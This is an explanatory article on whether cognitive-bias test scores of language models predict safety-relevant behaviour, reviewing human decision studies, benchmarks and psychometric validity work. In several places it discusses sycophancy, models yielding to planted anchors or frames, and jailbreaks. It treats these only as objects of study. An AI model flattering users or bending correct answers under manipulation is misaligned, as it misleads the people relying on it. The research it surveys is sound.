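# Do cognitive-bias tests of language models predict safety-relevant behavior?

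## How cognitive-bias tests of language models work

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgment. People depart from logic, probability or their own interests in the same direction often enough that the error is predictable. Much of the evidence comes from short written problems that researchers have given to students and professionals since the 1970s. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which allows it to answer questions. Researchers now give these models thousands of the same kind of problems and publish the results as bias scores.

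Whether those scores predict safety-relevant behavior is an open question. It matters because organisations use models to advise on decisions, to grade other models' output and, as agents, to carry out many-step tasks with software tools. A model that raises a budget estimate because of an irrelevant number in the prompt might also misjudge a risk, or be manipulated by someone who planted the number on purpose. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, evaluated 20 models with 30,000 tests and spent $793.55 on model access for the whole project. Observing an agent over weeks of real work costs far more, so a cheap test that predicted its behavior would be useful.

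### The experiments on people

Cognitive-bias tests go back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people assess probabilities and quantities with a few rules of thumb, called heuristics. People judge how likely something is by how well it fits a type or how easily examples come to mind, and they estimate quantities by adjusting from an initial value. These rules usually work well, but they leave out relevant information, such as how common the type is. The resulting errors are predictable, so an experimenter can know in advance which detail to change and which way the answers will move.

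Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward an irrelevant number seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel to give participants a number, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

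A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. The best-known test item, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), is about a disease that will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72 percent took the certain option. A second group chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths. In the first, 400 people would die for certain, and in the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die.

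The sunk-cost effect, or escalation of commitment, is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival brought out a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10 percent of the money. Another 60 students read about the same rival plane, but their company had spent nothing yet, and an employee was proposing to put the last $1 million of the research budget into such a project. Ten of them said the company should spend the money.

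That comparison was flawed because the two stories differed in the total price of the plane as well as in the money already spent, and a reader might expect a $1 million plane to be a poor one. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran the second story again with $10 million in place of $1 million and got the same split, 10 in favor and 50 against. Every test of this type needs two versions that differ only in the feature under study, because any other difference could also explain a gap between the answers.

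The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things together are more probable than one of them. This is an error because every case of both A and B is also a case of B, so P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85 percent of the original respondents picked the second option in the version with only those two.

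The Linda problem has a wrong answer, so a single reply can reveal the error. In the disease problem, it is reasonable to prefer either the certain rescue or the gamble, and the mistake is switching between them when only the wording has changed. With anchoring, you usually can't tell from a single estimate how far the number shifted it. These biases show only when two versions of a question are compared, and most tests of language models work this way.

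### From a questionnaire to a pair of prompts

To test a model, the experimenter writes two versions of the item. The treatment prompt contains the biasing feature and the control prompt doesn't, but ideally they are otherwise identical. Sometimes both prompts contain the feature at different settings. For example, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapts the wheel-of-fortune experiment into two prompts, one where the wheel has landed on 10 and one where it has landed on 65. Both continue with the higher-or-lower question, followed by a request for a best guess about African countries in the UN.

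A language model is easier to test individually for bias than a person. Someone who has read the first version of the disease problem will recognise the second, so the classic studies gave each version to a different group and measured the bias of a population. If a model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, the experimenter can give it both versions and measure the bias of that one model.

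Free-form replies are hard to compare, so the prompts usually end in a numbered list of options, such as seven grades from one extreme to the other or eleven steps from 0 to 100 percent. A model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When the temperature is above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so researchers usually run each prompt several times and average the answers. If a model's internal numbers are open to inspection, researchers can calculate the average without sampling. Valencia-Clavijo did this for six small open models, weighting each answer from 0% to 100% by the probability the model assigned to it.

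In early work of this kind, Binz and Schulz gave classic vignettes to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and found that it made several human-like errors. They also found limits in its reasoning and sensitivity to the experimental conditions, according to Valencia-Clavijo's summary.

Famous items such as the disease problem and Linda appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have seen them in training together with the explanation of the error. Either a good answer or a human-like wrong one could then reflect memory of the item. Valencia-Clavijo used the African-countries question only to check that the method worked, and based the rankings on variants about Asian, South American or French-speaking countries and on other pairs of anchors. Large benchmarks address the problem by generating new items from a template.

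### The bias score

The bias score is the size of the change between the two versions. In the notation of Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of models with different amounts of time to reason, it is

*s = k × (mean of treatment − mean of control) / (n − 1)*

Each mean is the average option number the model chose over repeated runs, and n is the number of options on the scale. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the human bias pushes answers up the scale and −1 if it pushes them down.

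On an anchoring item with eleven options, a high anchor should pull answers upward, so k = +1. If the model's answers average 4 without the anchor and 6 with it, the score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, so the anchor moved the average by a fifth of the scale. With a low anchor, k would be −1, and a fall from 6 to 4 would also give 0.2. On a seven-point scale, a move of two steps gives a higher score of 2/6, or about 0.33.

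A positive score means that the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and a negative score means that they shifted in the opposite direction, for example if the model abandoned a project more readily after spending money on it. Researchers report either the signed score s or its magnitude |s|, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model scores +0.3 on half of the framing items and −0.3 on the other half. Its average signed score is zero, which suggests no human-like framing bias, but its average magnitude is 0.3, which means its answers depend a good deal on wording. The signed score is more useful for judging whether models resemble people, but the magnitude may matter more for safety, because it is a problem if an irrelevant detail changes a decision in either direction.

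However, magnitude cannot fall below zero, so random variation inflates it. Averaging ten runs per prompt before taking the magnitude reduces this inflation to about a third of what it would be with a single run.

### How a large benchmark generates its items

Malberg and colleagues went from single hand-written test items to thousands. They started with a published chart of 188 biases and ranked them by how many management publications on Google Scholar mention each in connection with decisions. They took the top 30, then replaced three that they saw no way to test on a language model and two near-duplicates with the next five in the ranking. For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template, following an experiment from the psychological literature where they could. The templates have gaps for the details of a situation.

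The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name eight typical manager positions in each of 25 industry groups and invent a decision for each position. They read all 200 resulting scenarios. GPT-4o then adapted each pair of templates to each scenario by writing text for the gaps. When both templates had the same gap, the program copied the same text into both, so that the two versions stayed identical where they should. A separate generator supplied values such as the anchor. The 30,000 tests include five for each combination of the 200 scenarios and 30 biases.

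One anchoring test describes a marketing manager at a telecommunications company setting a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control prompt includes a multiple-choice question about what share to allocate, with options from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is the same except for a preceding question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent.

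Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand, ten per bias, and found three with flaws that could break the test's logic. For seven of the biases, the text filled into the templates must follow rules that a program can check, such as a ban on numbers. All the texts passed for four of these biases, and between 96.7 and 99.6 percent passed for the other three. The researchers chose not to use a language model to judge correctness because they considered such judges inconsistent and biased. The test items repeated one another's wording less than those in two earlier datasets did. GPT-4o wrote the items and was also one of the 20 models tested, which could have given it an advantage, but the researchers thought the effect was small because the templates left it little freedom.

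The model reasons freely about the options and picks one, and a second call to the same model extracts the choice from that answer. The options appear in reverse order in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favor certain positions in a list. Each prompt gets a single answer at temperature zero, so results are averaged over the thousand tests for each bias rather than over repeated runs.

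The score also differs from the formula above. It usually divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer, while the other formula divides it by the length of the scale. A move from 4 to 6 then has a size of 2/6, or 0.33, while a move from 8 to 10 has a size of 0.2, so the same two-point change counts for more near the bottom of the scale. Both scores run from −1 to +1, but the same value can represent shifts of different sizes, so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which formula each paper used.

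Malberg and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of them. The average score across models was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, and individual models' anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. Two biases had strongly negative average scores. One was status-quo bias, on which the models tended to favor change, whereas people tend to prefer the existing arrangement.

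The results include a dummy "model" that picks options at random. Its signed scores are close to zero, as they should be, but its average magnitude is 0.54, higher than that of any real model (0.32 to 0.41). A ranking by magnitude alone would therefore list the random model as the most biased. A low magnitude can also be misleading. The smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, was among the least biased by magnitude, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests.

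What the templates vary also matters, because tests of the same bias can vary different things. In the framing test, the model evaluates a performance figure given either as a success rate or as the matching failure rate, which is a different task from deciding whether to gamble with 600 lives. In the escalation-of-commitment test, the model reads that a past decision now looks mistaken, and the two versions differ in whether the model or someone else made that decision. The scenario involves no money already spent. Human research on escalation has studied personal responsibility, but Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that it strengthens the sunk-cost effect, so a model could do badly on the airline problem and well on this test.

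A few of the 30 tests change a feature that should matter, or arguably should. The planning-fallacy test adds the information that similar projects have overrun, which should affect the estimate, and counts a model as biased if it revises its estimate too little. In the risk-compensation test, a new rule makes a dangerous option safer, and a model counts as biased if it becomes more willing to choose that option, although some economists consider this response rational. The anchor of 87 percent is also less clearly irrelevant than a number from a wheel of fortune, because it appears in a manager's question and a reader may take it for a hint. An average over all 30 biases mixes these tests with ones in which the changed feature is clearly irrelevant.

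### What it means for a score to predict

Psychologists judge whether a test measures anything by checking its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when it is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. If a model's anchoring score is 0.4 with marketing budgets and 0.1 with logistics budgets, either the test is unreliable or the model has no single anchoring tendency to measure. Convergent validity is how well tests of related things agree. For example, a model that anchors strongly on questions about budgets should also anchor strongly on questions about UN membership. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behavior outside the test. Some papers use the term ecological validity for a closely related concept.

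Low reliability limits how well a test can predict behavior. In standard test theory, the expected observed correlation between two measures is their true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a bias test has a reliability of 0.5 and a safety measure has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.63. A weak correlation in published data can therefore mean that bias and safety are only weakly related, or merely that the test is noisy.

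"Predict" also has more than one sense. It can mean a correlation across models, so that those with higher anchoring scores also tend to have, say, worse calibration. Someone choosing between models could use such a correlation without knowing why it holds. But if it holds only because more capable models do better on both measures, an ordinary capability test would work just as well. "Predict" can also mean forecasting how a single model will behave in use. A developer with only one model needs this kind of forecast, and a trend across 20 models is little help if individual models scatter widely around it. Finally, it can mean a causal link, where removing the bias changes the other behavior. Anyone who hopes to make models safer by training biases out of them needs such a link. It can exist without any visible correlation, for instance if all current models have the bias to nearly the same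 degree.

For any of these senses, direct evidence comes from measuring both cognitive bias and safety-relevant behavior in the same models. Separate studies that find anchoring in some models and overconfidence in others can make a connection plausible, but they provide only indirect evidence.

Calibration is one of the three outcomes that matter most for safety. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the statements it makes with 90 percent confidence should be true. The idea that anchoring worsens calibration dates back to the start of the field. Tversky and Kahneman described studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, but the value fell outside in about 30 percent of cases. They attributed this partly to anchoring, because people start from their best guess and do not move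 far enough from it in either direction.

Resistance to manipulation is a model's ability to keep a correct answer, or a justified refusal, despite pressure from a user or planted text. One way to fail is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Salesmen and negotiators use anchors and frames to influence people, so a model that yields to them in a test may also yield to a person who uses them deliberately. However, a test anchor doesn't come with a person who argues, flatters or tries again.

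The remaining outcome is the quality of agents' decisions over many steps. An agent that has spent forty steps on a failing approach to a software problem is in something like the position of the airline president. Its bias is harder to measure because the investment is the agent's own earlier work, and the experimenter has to construct a matching case with the same problem but without the forty steps.

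## The view that bias scores say something about safety

Bias scores could be evidence about safety because they measure how far a model's answer moves when someone changes a feature of the prompt that should not matter, and many failures in use have the same form. A supplier opens a negotiation with an inflated price, a web page describes a risky step as the way to avoid a loss, or a project log repeatedly mentions the months already spent. Each gives the model material that deserves little or no weight. A model that gives such material weight in a test, where nobody is trying to mislead it, will probably also do so when somebody is. On this argument, a bias score may even understate the danger, because a manipulator can search for the anchor that works best, while a test author usually writes one version of each item.

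The argument depends on models being sensitive to irrelevant features in general. If a model anchored only on questions about the United Nations, its score would not help predict its behavior on other tasks. Supporters need evidence that irrelevant features change models' answers across many kinds of task, and that models more sensitive to these features in tests are also more sensitive to them in use. They have a good deal of evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

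### Irrelevant features outside the classic puzzles

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task unlike Tversky and Kahneman's problems. The researchers gave popular open models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a mechanic calls a customer to say that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. The researchers then added a sentence before it with a pronoun that revealed the customer's gender. That pronoun is no evidence about the mechanic, but it shifted every model's answers and predicted the chosen pronoun better than gender stereotypes about the role did. In 19 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the model, a uniform habit such as repeating the earlier pronoun could not explain the shift.

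This supports the idea of a general sensitivity, but the task makes models unusually easy to influence. Neither pronoun is wrong, so a model loses no accuracy by following the cue. Suppose a cue changes the log-odds of an answer by a fixed amount (the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability and the alternative's). A cue strong enough to raise an answer's probability from 50 to 73 percent on an open question would lower the probability of a well-supported answer only from 99 to 97 percent. Resistance to manipulation mostly concerns answers and refusals that the model has good grounds for, and the same cue might have little effect on those.

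*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) collects similar findings from tests of moral, cultural and political views. In several audits, results changed with the order, wording or labels of the answer options. Other researchers found that the emotional tone of irrelevant text can change the content of a reply.

*CogBias* (2026), a study of three models, infers risks in practical applications from bias scores. The models' choices depended on the order of the options in 30 to 66 percent of cases, which the study treats as a threat to the reliability of models that grade other models' output. Biasing features also shifted the models' judgments by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, which the study treats as a risk for medical triage and financial forecasting. The inference about grading is fairly safe, because a model that compares two answers must read them in some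 order, so the test closely resembles the task. The inference about triage assumes that a shift of a few points on a test item would recur with a real patient's record. Even then, the shift would change the decision only for patients already close to the threshold.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tested whether recent models follow a user's slant. The effect was modest when the user only stated a belief. When the prompt told the model to support or challenge a position, every model moved significantly in that direction, and more reasoning did not reduce the effect. Gemini 3 Pro Preview moved the most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least. However, a model that supports a position on request may simply be doing as asked, so the modest effect of a stated belief is the better parallel to the effect of an anchor or a frame.

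### The argument from a common origin

Supporters also have an explanation for why the sensitivity would be general. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on errors in models' reasoning and sorts them into types. Fundamental failures come from the way developers build and train models, and they affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in particular domains. Robustness issues occur when a model performs adequately until the task changes slightly. The survey classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures that appear as robustness issues across a wide range of applications.

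Song and colleagues trace the biases to three causes. Models learn from human writing, which contains the errors people make. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes each word using only the words before it. This favors some positions in a text regardless of the training data. Finally, many developers train models on the ratings of human judges, who have their own biases.

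The most direct link between bias scores and safety is the ratings used to train models. If judges prefer answers that agree with them and are also swayed by favorable framing, a model trained on their ratings will learn both sycophancy and framing effects. A framing score would then be an easy-to-measure indicator of how much the model has learned its judges' biases.

Even if biases and safety failures have a common origin, a model with more of one won't necessarily have more of the other. Developers train most models on much the same kinds of public text, so if the argument is right, nearly all models will share a bias. That is no reason to expect the model with the higher score to be more dangerous. The causes are also separate. A developer could change the ratings without changing the design, so a model's order bias may reveal little about its sycophancy. Song and colleagues add that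 a bias reduced in one setting often returns when the context changes. This suggests that the bias has deep roots, which the argument depends on, but it also makes a low score in one setting weak evidence about the next.

The survey also links inconsistent moral judgments to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. This is indirect evidence about whether bias scores predict safety, because inconsistent moral judgment is a different failure from anchoring or framing, and the survey draws on separate studies of each.

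### What similar tests predict in people

Psychologists have a longer record of checking such tests against behavior. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. One of its six tasks measures resistance to framing and another measures resistance to sunk costs, but none measures anchoring. In one sunk-cost item, people are asked whether they would keep eating a big dessert they ordered but are now too full to want. The other four tasks test whether people can apply a stated rule for choosing a product, judge probabilities consistently, recognize how much they know, and estimate what their peers consider acceptable.

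The researchers gave the battery to 360 people in Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad outcomes, ranging from bankruptcy to sunburn blisters, they had experienced, mostly over the past ten years. Most outcomes counted only for people who could have experienced them. Missing a flight, for example, counted only for people who had taken a plane trip. People with better scores on the battery reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, according to UBC Sauder's *Adult Decision Making Competence* page, a business school's summary of research on the battery, so the scores account for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes.

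Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) examined the same data one outcome at a time in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*. The lower-scoring half of the sample had experienced 32.3 percent of the negative outcomes they could have had, compared with 24.8 percent for the higher-scoring half. Some gaps were wider than this. Among people who had rented a home, 23.6 percent of low scorers had been thrown out before the lease ended, compared with 3.4 percent of high scorers. A few outcomes were more common among high scorers, including having over $5,000 of credit card debt.

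Intelligence could also explain the link between battery scores and life outcomes. Scores on the battery correlate at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, and at 0.50 with reading comprehension. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020), in *Decision-Making Competence*, report that the link remained after they controlled for both tests and for socioeconomic status. Age and socioeconomic status explain a good part of the link. In the 2015 reanalysis, controlling for them but not for intelligence reduced the standardized coefficient from −0.26 to −0.15.

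Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) give figures for cognitive ability itself in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, an 11-year follow-up. Their participants came from a long-running study of young people, some of whom had fathers with a substance-use disorder. At about age 19, 524 of them took a youth version of the battery, and 146 of these took the adult version at 30. The two overall scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after the researchers controlled for vocabulary and for a combined measure of reasoning and self-control. The table gives correlations between the youth score and some of the risky behaviors in the study.

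| Behavior | Age when measured | Correlation with score at 19 | After control for cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (mother's report) | 14 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Number of sexual partners | 16 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Cannabis use | 16 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Cannabis use | 19 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Cannabis use | 22 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Alcohol use | 22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Once cognitive ability is controlled for, the battery accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in any of these behaviors. Most of the behavior also came before the test, so the correlations don't show that the score predicts later behavior. The only later measurements were of alcohol and cannabis use at 22, and neither had a statistically significant link with the score after the same control. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues mention another study in which decision-making competence at age 10 or 11 did predict problems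 with other people two years later.

Studies with other tests also found modest links. In *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks* (2016), Toplak, West and Stanovich gave a community sample five tasks, including one on belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. People who did better had somewhat fewer problems with money and computer security. Task performance and thinking styles still predicted outcomes after the researchers controlled for education and sex, but this is a weaker test than controlling for intelligence.

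The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (2015) gave the test to 384 British adults along with the inventory of bad outcomes. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for 2 percent of the variation, and it was no longer significant once they controlled for personality and decision-making style. The test does seem to measure more than mathematical skill. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues found that an eight-item version had greater predictive validity than eight comparably difficult mathematics problems without a tempting wrong answer.

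In *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, Geisler and Allwood (2015) found almost no relationship between the battery and life outcomes in two groups of Swedish professionals. Among 90 police investigators, the battery did not significantly improve predictions of life satisfaction or daily hassles. Among 111 social workers, none of its tasks correlated significantly with the inventory of bad outcomes. The study's design made relationships harder to detect. Geisler and Allwood left out the confidence task and removed six of the outcomes, including a night in jail. They also analyzed the tasks one by one, and single tasks are noisy. The sunk-cost task, for example, had a reliability of only 0.47 among the social workers. An average of six tasks may predict outcomes that no single task does.

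Framing and sunk costs are among the weaker parts of the battery, which matters for the comparison with language models. In the follow-up by Parker and colleagues, scores at age 19 and age 30 correlated at 0.17 for framing and 0.18 for sunk costs, compared with 0.55 for applying decision rules. The youth version had only two sunk-cost questions, with a reliability of 0.13. The evidence from people therefore supports a broad battery, whose tasks correlate only weakly with one another, much more strongly than it supports a framing or sunk-cost score alone.

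Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, used these scales in a setting closer to AI safety. They analyzed the behavior of 33 security professionals who spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. Before the exercise, the participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a questionnaire about their appetite for risk, and two sets of framing items from the adult battery. All four measures predicted which techniques they used, but their level of expertise did not. Participants with higher reflection scores spent less effort scanning the network and moved more often between machines inside it. A score one standard deviation higher went with a ratio of this movement to scanning that was 2.3 times as high.

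The framing results are difficult to interpret. The two sets of items correlated at 0.74, yet people with higher scores did more scanning on one set and less on the other. The original battery words the same choices positively in one set and negatively in the other, and measures resistance to framing by how closely a person's answers match across the two. A score on one set alone could reflect something else, such as a liking for gambles.

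The study's statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The counts of techniques were 3.6 times as variable as the statistical model assumes. A common rough correction multiplies the standard errors by the square root of that figure, about 1.9. With this correction, none of the twelve individual effects the study lists as significant would remain significant, although the overall results for cognitive reflection and one of the framing sets would. Also, preferring one technique to another is a matter of style, not of deciding well or badly.

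### From people to models

Even a solid result in people would carry over to models only in part. The human studies rank individuals within a large and varied population. There are far fewer models, and many come from the same few companies and share designs or training data. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark covers 20 models. Even if all 20 were independent, an observed correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.29, the size found in Pittsburgh. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 90 independent models, and more if the models are related, because two versions of one model provide less information than two independent ones.

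A model's size and post-training could affect both its bias score and its behavior in use, so the two could be correlated even if the bias doesn't cause the behavior. Socioeconomic status raises the same problem in studies of people. In the Pittsburgh sample, people of lower status scored much lower on the battery (a correlation of −0.52), and poverty leads to evictions and unpaid bills for reasons other than bad judgment.

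A model can answer thousands of test questions, far more than most people would, so its biases could be measured more reliably. The adult sunk-cost task has ten questions and a reliability of 0.55. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a hundred questions of the same quality would raise that to about 0.92. If noise keeps the human correlations small, tests of models could find larger ones.

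In the pronoun experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave models isolated sentences, and the answers correlated with cultural stereotypes about the roles. That correlation weakened or disappeared when a single sentence came first. Bias tests mostly use isolated prompts, while a model in use reads instructions, documents and earlier conversation before it answers. Even a very precise score from many isolated prompts could therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves after reading all that text.

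### When the number is information

A more basic objection is that some responses that count as bias are reasonable. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers should judge a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard called ecological rationality. A simple rule that ignores most of the available information can do very well in the right environment, and a laboratory puzzle may be one of the few places where it fails.

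For language models, the objection is that numbers in a prompt are usually informative. If a user asks whether a repair will cost more than $2,000, the real cost is probably not $30. A model that moves its estimate toward $2,000 is using evidence, so a test that counts the whole shift as bias penalizes a sensible inference.

Frames can carry information too. Parker and colleagues (2018) point out that people rate a team as more successful when they read about its 60 percent success rate than its 40 percent failure rate. This may reflect a conversational norm of describing successful teams by their successes and failing teams by their failures. Malberg and colleagues' framing test uses the same contrast between success and failure rates, so part of the effect they measured could be a reasonable inference from the speaker's choice of words. If so, some models with high bias scores may just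 be good at picking up hints, which would not obviously make them less safe.

The reply is that a good test item makes the irrelevant feature plainly uninformative. Tversky and Kahneman spun their wheel in front of the participants, who had no reason to think the result was related to the question about Africa. The adult battery has an equally clear sunk-cost item, which Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reprint. You have paid $100 toward a $200 ring and still owe $100 when a shop across the street starts selling the same ring for $90. The money already paid is gone either way and isn't evidence of either ring's quality, so staying with the first shop wastes $10. Ecological rationality can explain where the habit behind a biased answer came from, but on items like these the answer is still wrong.

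Such items are harder to write for a model because it cannot watch a wheel spin. It reads a sentence that somebody chose to include, and that choice could itself be a hint. A careful prompt would state where the number came from and that it is irrelevant to the question. In the pronoun experiment, the customer's gender was irrelevant to the mechanic's and the answers still changed, so at least some of the sensitivity goes beyond reasonable inference.

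The objection may even strengthen the case for testing how easily a model can be manipulated. A planted anchor works because numbers are usually informative. A model that trusts them can give sensible answers to honest users and still be easy for a dishonest one to exploit. A safe model would give more weight to an accountant's figure than to a random number or a salesman's opening price. Uninformative anchors alone can't show whether a model does this, because a model that ignores every number would get the same perfect score as one that weighs its sources well. Testers could distinguish the two by adding a version of each item with a number the model should use.

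## The view that they do not, and the case for tests close to the task

Psychologists could check their tests against real-life outcomes such as evictions and unpaid bills. The validity they found does not carry over to language models, because the link between answers and behavior depended on human psychology. A person who hates to waste money probably draws on the same habit when answering a questionnaire and when eating at a restaurant. A model generates text both when it answers a test item and when it acts as an assistant, but post-training may have shaped one behavior and barely affected the other.

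Skeptics draw different conclusions from this. Some hold that tests borrowed from psychology do not carry over to models, so researchers can learn little from a score beyond how the model answers that test. Others accept that a single bias can matter, but think researchers have to measure it in the setting where the model will work.

### Questionnaires that failed to predict behavior

The clearest evidence for the first conclusion comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One has 22 statements about women and men, such as "Women are too easily offended." Another has eight items about attitudes toward Black people, and the third has 30 about moral values such as fairness, respect for authority and purity.

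The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. They measured sexism by requesting reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with matching ages and occupations and counting the stereotyped words. They measured racism by having white and Black users ask where to live in ten American cities and comparing how prosperous the recommended neighborhoods were. They tested morality by collecting the models' advice on 227 dilemmas and used GPT-4o to classify which values the advice supported. Its classifications matched human ones in 88 of 100 cases.

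The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a sample of 144 people did. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon made little difference to most models. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, although the 14-billion-parameter version kept 91 percent.

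Scores on different questionnaires were also related in the way theory predicts. In an earlier version of the study, with 13 models, sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.53. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. Fairness correlated at −0.28 with hostile sexism. On their own, these correlations might suggest that the questionnaires worked.

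However, the questionnaire scores did not predict behavior. Every correlation between a questionnaire and its matching task was either negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, the earlier version found moderate to strong negative correlations (by the usual convention, between −0.4 and −0.9). The models with the least prejudiced answers tended to write the most stereotyped letters and give the most unequal housing advice. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or race triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

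Model size could also explain the result for racism. The gap in favor of white users was 0.01 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.37 for the largest, and it rose from 0.86 to 3.21 across the Qwen 2.5 models. A model has to know something about a city's neighborhoods before it can steer people by race, and the smallest models may have lacked that knowledge. Larger models also tended to give less racist answers on the questionnaire. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation, which might not appear among equally capable models.

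The measure of sexism also has a flaw. Its list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his." A letter about Kelly therefore gains a point for "her work," while a letter about Joseph gains none for "his work."

The sample was also small. Only 16 models completed the tasks, so the weak positive correlations are compatible with no link or with one as strong as the 0.29 found in Pittsburgh. Larger samples are feasible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

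Jung and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that a test valid in people is valid in models, even when its scores are consistent with one another. But it is only indirect evidence about anchoring or framing scores, mainly because these questionnaires measure stated opinions. A developer can train a model to express approved opinions without changing much else, whereas an anchoring score is already a small sample of behavior.

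Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They gave four older models a survey about product recommendations on Amazon and found that the answers "generally met all validity criteria," including predictive validity. But the outcome used to test predictive validity was the model's stated intention to buy from Amazon, which is another questionnaire answer rather than observed behavior.

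### What a model's description of itself predicts

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's answers about itself do match its behavior. Many earlier studies used the Big Five, a questionnaire about broad traits such as agreeableness. Even in people, these traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behavior, while an intention to do one specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. The researchers therefore wrote specific questions, for example about turning over cards carefully in a certain card game.

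The researchers gave 11 models these questions and four tasks. The models took risks in the card game, faced social pressure to conform, and stated and revised their confidence in answers, which the study treats as a test of honesty. They also took an implicit association test, which measures how readily someone pairs social groups with stereotypes. For each model, the researchers varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and calculated correlations between its answers and its behavior across these settings. The results therefore show whether a model's answers and behavior vary together, but not whether the most sycophantic model describes itself as the most sycophantic.

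| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Match between behavior in the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

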